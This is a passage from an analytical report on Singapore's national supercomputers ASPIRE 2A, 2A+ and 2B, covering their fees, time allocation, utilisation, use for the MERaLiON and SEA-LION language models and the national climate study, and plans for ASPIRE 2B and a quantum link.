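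ASPIRE 2A allows a better test because HPE's S$40 million contract is public. If every CPU core and A100 were busy all year at the RIE rate, the machine would earn about S$6.7 million, four fifths of it from CPUs. At that pace, fees would take six years to match the contract, even with no running costs, and the machine would then be close to retirement. In practice it would take longer, because no supercomputer is full all the time.

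So the fees recover at most part of the running costs. For RIE-funded projects they don't bring in outside money, since the NRF pays for both NSCC and the research budget the grants come from. But the fees can make researchers think before reserving time they may not need, and billing by forecast suits that purpose much better than it suits cost recovery.

### Is there too little computing time?

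NSCC Singapore's *Resource Allocation Policy* refers to an "unprecedented surge in demand", and the centre warns applicants in its 2026 policy that it can't meet all requests. Its chief executive, Terence Hung, told Asian Scientist in November 2024 that continued growth would probably require exascale computing (at least 1,000 petaflops). A written answer to Parliament the same month said the two machines would "help to address the growing demand" (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Current and Projected AI-Specific Computing Power Availability and Plans for National Cloud*, 2024).

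The most concrete number is in a chart in Tan's presentation, apparently a projection of demand, which gives 4,900 GPUs for national programmes alone. ASPIRE 2A and 2A+ together have 672, and even with ASPIRE 2B the total is less than half of 4,900. But the forecast may exceed actual use, because it was made by people who hope for cheap GPUs and came from a centre that was seeking its next grant.

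NSCC does not seem to publish how busy the machines are, how long jobs wait or how many applications SRAC rejects. As a rough estimate of early use, Tan's figure of 400 million CPU and GPU hours provided on ASPIRE 2A equals 58 per cent of the core-hours available between July 2023 and his talk, or less if it includes the early-use period. Actual use could also be lower if "provided" includes hours that were awarded but not used. Either way, the machine had spare capacity in its first year, though the GPUs may have been much busier than the CPUs.

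The clawback in NSCC's billing rules also suggests that some projects reserve far more than they use. Researchers can therefore face a shortage of awards while some of the hardware is idle. The price cuts also suggest spare capacity, since a seller with too many customers would normally raise prices. But NSCC rations time by committee rather than by price, and lower prices make the committee's job harder.

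Applicants it rejects are supposed to turn to commercial clouds. But in the spring of 2026 these were short of GPUs too, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". Even applicants with the budget to pay commercial rates might not have found a cluster to rent.

### National priorities or open access

The best argument for steering time to national projects is that large blocks of linked GPUs are hard to get anywhere else. A student who needs one GPU can rent it by the hour or use one in the department, but a team that needs 64 connected by a fast network has few other options. The machine has only 320 GPUs, so that team would struggle to get 64 if hundreds of small users came first. It also makes little sense for the NRF to fund a five-year programme without securing the computing time it needs.

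However, NRF officials hold a majority on the committee, so the organisation that chose which research to fund also has the main say over which research gets computing time. An idea that doesn't fit the national plan can be refused both funding and computing time for the same reason. The size requirement also disadvantages useful research made up of many small calculations, and two calls a year are infrequent for a field that moves as fast as AI. The institutional share partly addresses these problems, because universities can use it to support work that SRAC would turn down.

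The argument for steering time to RIE-funded projects is much stronger for the GPUs than for ASPIRE 2A's CPU cores. NSCC reserves 60 per cent of both for these projects, but it gave rising demand for GPUs as a reason for the 2026 revision and didn't mention a shortage of CPUs. Unless the CPU nodes are also full, NSCC could open more of them to researchers without national grants with little effect on other users. It could easily show whether they are full by publishing their utilisation.

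## What has been run on them and their part in the national AI strategy

The best-documented work on ASPIRE 2A+ is MERaLiON, a family of AI models that handle speech as well as text. A*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research develops them for Singapore and its neighbours, where many people switch languages mid-sentence. The institute released the first in December 2024.

### How the MERaLiON team used the machines

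The main model, MERaLiON-AudioLLM, has about 10 billion parameters in three parts (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *MERaLiON-AudioLLM*). An encoder adapted from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns a short recording into 1,500 lists of numbers. A small adaptor network merges every 15 of these into one and converts the resulting 100 lists into the form a language model uses to represent words. A language model called SEA-LION v3 then processes them with a written instruction, such as a request to translate, and generates the answer.

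The team trained this combination on 260,000 hours of speech in two days, using 128 of the H100s. The run took 6,144 card-hours, which would cost about S$6,000 at the current RIE price. It was short partly because the team started from existing models. The team trained the encoder and the adaptor in full, but left SEA-LION's own parameters unchanged and trained only small tables added to them.

MERaLiON did very well on Singaporean speech. On sentences full of local names, it got about 5 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 19 per cent for the best of three rival speech models. But its error rate was still 40 per cent when speakers mixed Singlish and another language. It was also worse at answering questions about recordings than a simpler system in which Whisper transcribes the recording and SEA-LION works from the transcript. On questions about public speeches in Singapore, for example,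 MERaLiON scored 60 and the simpler system scored 73.

The team did some of its largest training abroad. *MERaLiON-SpeechEncoder* (Huzaifah, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate speech model that the team first trained on 12 A100s with 40 GB of memory each. These may have been in ASPIRE 2A, whose A100s have the same amount of memory. The full training took about 25 days on 128 AMD GPUs in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. In *MERaLiON*, NSCC Singapore nevertheless lists this model among those its resources made possible.

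Later versions added more languages, and the third series can also speak Hokkien. By June 2026, 21 products used MERaLiON, and the models and datasets had nearly a million downloads, according to NSCC Singapore's *Singapore Launches Next-Generation Supercomputer to Scale AI* (2026). The charity Lion Befrienders uses MERaLiON to automate some of its check-in calls to elderly people.

Polyglot-Lion, a much cheaper rival, raises the question of how much computing such models need. MERaLiON's second-generation speech recogniser again took 128 H100s for 48 hours, which would cost about US$18,900 on a commercial cloud, according to *Polyglot-Lion* (2026). The Polyglot-Lion team spent an estimated US$81 on one GPU and reached an average error rate of 14.9 per cent, compared with 14.3 for MERaLiON. That sum excludes the cost of training Qwen3-ASR, the Alibaba speech recogniser that the team fine-tuned.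 A small team can therefore avoid most of the work if someone else has released a good model to start from.

### From 340 days to six

At the 2024 launch, Heng said that training MERaLiON's models had taken over 340 days on older hardware, which he didn't name, and now took under six. NSCC Singapore's *Enabling Southeast Asia's Empathetic AI* gives a less precise comparison, with training time falling from "several months" to between 14 hours and six days.

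Heng's figures of 340 days and six days imply a speed-up of about 57 times, which can't come from the new machine alone. ASPIRE 2A+ is only about three times as fast for training as all the A100s in ASPIRE 2A combined, and one H100 is about three times as fast as one A100. The rest of the speed-up must come mainly from using more GPUs. If the six-day run used 128 H100s, as the published run did, the same work would take 340 days on about seven A100s, or roughly one of ASPIRE 2A's eight-GPU nodes.

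So the claim is plausible as a comparison between one server and a large share of a supercomputer. It probably exaggerates how long the team would otherwise have waited, because the researchers already had access to LUMI and to Taipei-1, an NVIDIA machine in Taiwan. The 340 days may well have been calculated rather than measured.

### SEA-LION, mostly a product of commercial clouds

SEA-LION, the language model inside MERaLiON-AudioLLM, comes from AI Singapore, a national programme that the NRF launched. Both model families belong to the S$70 million National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. A*STAR's *I²R Techs & Solutions* describes the whole programme as drawing on NSCC's computers, so it is easy to assume that AI Singapore trained SEA-LION there too. The published hardware details point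 elsewhere:

| SEA-LION version | Starting model | GPUs | Location | Main training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 billion parameters | None | 256 A100s | Amazon's cloud | 14 days |
| 3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 64 H100s | Amazon's cloud | 6 days |
| 3, 9 billion | Gemma 2 | 64 H100s | Amazon's cloud or Singtel | 10 days |
| 4, 27 billion | Gemma 3 | Not stated | Google's cloud | Not stated |
| 4.8, 30 billion | Nemotron 3 | 32 H200s | Not stated | 4.8 days |
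| 4.8, 120 billion | Nemotron 3 | 32 H200s | Not stated | 7.8 days |

The details for version 1 come from Computer Weekly and those for version 4 from Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Sources conflict on whose computers were used for the larger of the two version 3 models. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *SEA-LION* that they used Amazon's cloud for both, while AI Singapore's model card lists servers from Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms company. Neither account involves NSCC. AI Singapore also rented computing from Firmus, a commercial provider (Firmus, 2025).

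SEA-LION v4.8 can't have been trained on ASPIRE 2A or 2A+, because *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) lists H200 chips and neither machine has any. It could have been trained on ASPIRE 2B, which has H200s and opened three months before the report came out, or on one of the many commercial clouds that also have them. AI Singapore may have run smaller experiments at NSCC, and the MERaLiON team did run SEA-LION v3 there. But no published account seems to describe the main training of any SEA-LION version on ASPIRE 2A or 2A+.

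### The climate study and the propellers

The most prominent use of NSCC's computers outside AI is the Third National Climate Change Study (V3), which the Centre for Climate Research Singapore released on 5 January 2024. It projects higher temperatures, more wet and dry extremes and a faster rise in sea level by the end of the century, according to Meteorological Service Singapore's *Singapore's Third National Climate Change Study (V3)* (2024). Planners have used the results to help design coastal defences.

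The boxes in a global climate model are 100 km or more across, so all of Singapore fits inside one. The centre therefore used downscaling. Its own regional model takes the winds, temperature and moisture at the edges of the region from a global model, then calculates the weather inside on a much finer grid. The centre did this with six global models, using boxes of 8 km for Southeast Asia and 2 km for Singapore, according to Eco-Business' *By 2050, today's extreme annual temperatures may become the daily norm*.

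Going from an 8 km grid to a 2 km grid means 16 times as many boxes over the same area, and the time steps must be about four times shorter to keep the calculation stable. The same area therefore takes roughly 64 times as much computation, which is why the 2 km grid covers only a small region. But at 2 km the model can simulate large thunderstorms directly, while a coarser model has to estimate their average effect.

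The centre simulated more than 3,000 years of climate in under four years. The study covers low, medium and high emissions, the environment minister, Grace Fu, said in *Symposium on Singapore's Third National Climate Change Study*. If the centre ran all six models under all three scenarios from 2015 to 2100, those runs would account for about 1,500 of the simulated years. Simulations of the past and the 2 km runs could account for the rest.

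Official accounts are unreliable on which machines did this work. NSCC Singapore's October 2024 release presents the study as an example of what ASPIRE 2A and 2A+ were "already delivering", but ASPIRE 2A+ can't have contributed because it had no users until months after the study came out. The Straits Times credits ASPIRE 2A, which could have run the later stages. However, its regular operation began only six months before publication, and early use began no sooner than late 2022.

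Most of the simulation probably ran on older machines. NSCC Singapore's *Köppen System* calls Köppen, the small climate computer from 2020, "crucial" to the study. The climate centre also had its own Cray supercomputer, Athena. Asian Scientist's *Keeping Singapore Cool* (2021) says the centre planned to use up to 3.2 petaflops at NSCC for the projections. ASPIRE 1 and Köppen had about 1.2 petaflops between them, so the centre was probably counting on ASPIRE 2A, which arrived more than a year late. The centre doesn't seem to have published how it divided the work among the machines.

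Mencast, a Singaporean marine engineering company, used ASPIRE 2A to design ship propellers. According to Teo, its engineers explored more than 10,000 designs in days, when 20 had previously taken weeks. The Straits Times reports that the 10,000 designs took days "instead of months". At the earlier rate Teo gives, they would have taken decades, so the two accounts must describe different comparisons. Mencast's platform combines AI with detailed simulations. The AI probably screened most of the designs, in which case much of the gain came from a change of method rather than a faster computer.

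### What the AI strategy asks of public computing

Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0, published in December 2023, lists ten "enablers" of AI development, including computing power, data and talent. NSCC's machines supply part of the computing power, mainly for public research. When ASPIRE 2A+ opened, Frontier Enterprise described it as supporting the strategy.

Two funding programmes, neither of them a budget for NSCC, create work for such machines because researchers who win grants need somewhere to run their models. At the 2024 launch, Heng said the NRF was setting aside S$120 million for AI for Science, which uses AI to speed up discoveries in fields such as materials and biomedicine. Teo said in June 2026 that the government had also committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and to training AI researchers.

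The government updated the strategy's priorities in May 2026. It wants to transform key industries, make AI use normal across the economy and strengthen Singapore as an AI hub. A new National AI Council, chaired by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, will direct "missions" in connectivity, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

Much of this will happen inside companies, and NSCC is not their main source of computing. A bank's customer chatbot has to be always on, while NSCC's machines run research jobs from a queue. The government has a separate scheme for companies, the Enterprise Compute Initiative, which Wong announced in the 2025 budget. It has up to S$150 million to help firms get AI tools and computing from commercial cloud providers.

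### ASPIRE 2B and what is left for the older machines

The S$270 million grant of 2024 paid for ASPIRE 2B, which is at Nanyang Technological University. It has 1,536 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and 184,320 AMD processor cores. NSCC's figure of up to 115 petaflops is again a theoretical FP64 peak, with about 103 from the GPUs and 12 from the CPUs. The total is 3.7 times the combined peak of ASPIRE 2A and 2A+.

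An H200 has 141 GB of memory to an H100's 80 GB but the same peak speed, so ASPIRE 2B is almost five times as fast as ASPIRE 2A+ for training. Training the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 22 hours on ASPIRE 2B, compared with four to five days using all of ASPIRE 2A+. Climate and materials researchers may gain nearly as much from ASPIRE 2B's CPUs, which have almost four times the peak speed of those in ASPIRE 2A.

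NSCC has named three national projects for the new machine. The MERaLiON team will train larger models that also handle video. The climate centre will prepare its fourth national study, using AI alongside physical simulation. SIMFONI, a programme that develops medical AI for Singapore, will train models on patient records.

ASPIRE 2A and 2A+ stay in service alongside the newer ASPIRE 2B. NSCC assigns simulations that rely on CPUs to ASPIRE 2A, and AI and other GPU work to ASPIRE 2A+. The two older machines will matter more to small users, since ASPIRE 2B reserves no time for start-ups or training courses. The biggest national projects should free up time on them by moving to ASPIRE 2B, though NSCC hasn't changed how it divides time on the older machines in response.

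### The link to a quantum computer

NSCC also plans to connect ASPIRE 2B to Helios, a 98-qubit quantum computer from Quantinuum. In a typical hybrid calculation, the supercomputer chooses settings for a short quantum program, Helios runs it many times, and the supercomputer uses the measurements to choose better settings. The cycle repeats until the answer stops improving. Researchers hope to calculate the properties of molecules and materials this way.

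Researchers already use ASPIRE 2A+ to simulate quantum programs, but memory limits how many qubits they can simulate exactly. A full description of n qubits takes 2^n numbers of 16 bytes each. The GPUs of ASPIRE 2A+ have enough memory for 40 qubits, and those of ASPIRE 2B, with more than eight times as much memory, can handle only 43. Simulations of larger quantum programs rely on shortcuts, such as tensor networks, that work only when the qubits are not too strongly entangled.

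The NRF has provided S$24.5 million for a hybrid computing programme, and NSCC expected Helios to arrive around the end of 2026, according to NSCC Singapore's *From a game-changing 2025 to a milestone 2026*. As of early December 2026, NSCC did not appear to have announced that Helios had been installed. Its benefits are also uncertain. "We don't fully know what it can unlock," Teo said at the launch.

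### The case for a national machine

Teo also said that ASPIRE 2B was "nowhere near the cluster sizes available to frontier model developers". xAI's Colossus had about 130 times as many AI chips in 2025. Singapore therefore can't justify its machines as a way to compete with the leading AI companies, and its ministers don't present them that way.

They argue instead that Southeast Asia needs models that know its languages. Companies do most of their safety training in English, so users can sometimes get harmful answers by asking in another language, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Local training can also improve a model's general ability. The larger SEA-LION v4.8 model scored 63.4 on a test of Southeast Asian languages, compared with 49.3 for the NVIDIA model it started from.

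SEA-LION is good evidence for building local models but weak evidence for having a national supercomputer, because AI Singapore built most versions on rented machines. Most versions also start from American models and inherit their limitations. NVIDIA's model, for example, splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION version did, which makes the text slower and more expensive to process. Training the model on more text in those languages doesn't fix this. The developers would have to rework its vocabulary or train a new model from scratch, which takes far more computing. AI Singapore did train the first SEA-LION version from scratch, but it used Amazon's cloud.

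An RIE project pays about a quarter of the market rate for an H100 on the national machine, and its time is secure even when commercial clouds are full. Teo said that researchers could now run work in Singapore that they previously had to send overseas. MERaLiON's 25 days in Finland are an example of such work, though they also show that foreign partners can fill a gap.

Sensitive data may be a better reason. Hospitals could be unwilling or unable to send patient records to a foreign cloud, and SIMFONI needs large numbers of them. But a commercial data centre in Singapore could also keep the records in the country, and the attack on ASPIRE 2A showed that public ownership doesn't make a computer secure. The argument depends on NSCC protecting the data better than a good commercial provider would.

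### Skilled users and idle GPUs

More hardware helps only if enough people can use it. Quek, who chairs NSCC's steering committee, called talent the "crucial element" in Asian Scientist's *Flag-Bearers Of Innovation* (2024). A scientist may know a lot about proteins or rainfall without knowing how to split a calculation across 64 GPUs, and moving an old CPU program to GPUs can take months of specialist work.

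NSCC trained 586 people in 2025. Its chief executive said in June 2026 that part of the S$270 million had gone towards equipping 1,000 specialists to operate supercomputers, according to The Straits Times. It isn't clear how much training makes someone a specialist. The introductory workshops for ASPIRE 2A cover basics such as setting up an account and writing a job script.

NSCC's figures for 2025 suggest that capacity was not the only limit on research. They give hours used rather than utilisation rates, but the rates follow from the size of the machines:

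| Processors | Hours used in 2025 | Share of all available hours |
|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE 2A, CPU cores | 537.76 million | 58% |
| ASPIRE 2A, A100s | 1.32 million | 43% |
| ASPIRE 2A+, H100s | 1.96 million | 70% |

No shared machine reaches 100 per cent utilisation, because of maintenance and because nodes stand idle while the scheduler gathers enough of them for a large job. By that standard, the H100s were fairly busy. The A100s were idle more than half the time, which may be why NSCC cut their price the most in 2026.

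If an A100 counts as a third of an H200, all the GPU work done on both older machines in 2025 would fill less than a fifth of ASPIRE 2B. Demand was probably higher than the figures show, since they leave out researchers whose applications failed, and SIMFONI and the larger MERaLiON models will need a lot of computing time. But even if every existing project moved to ASPIRE 2B, GPU use would have to grow almost fourfold to keep it as busy as ASPIRE 2A+ was in 2025.
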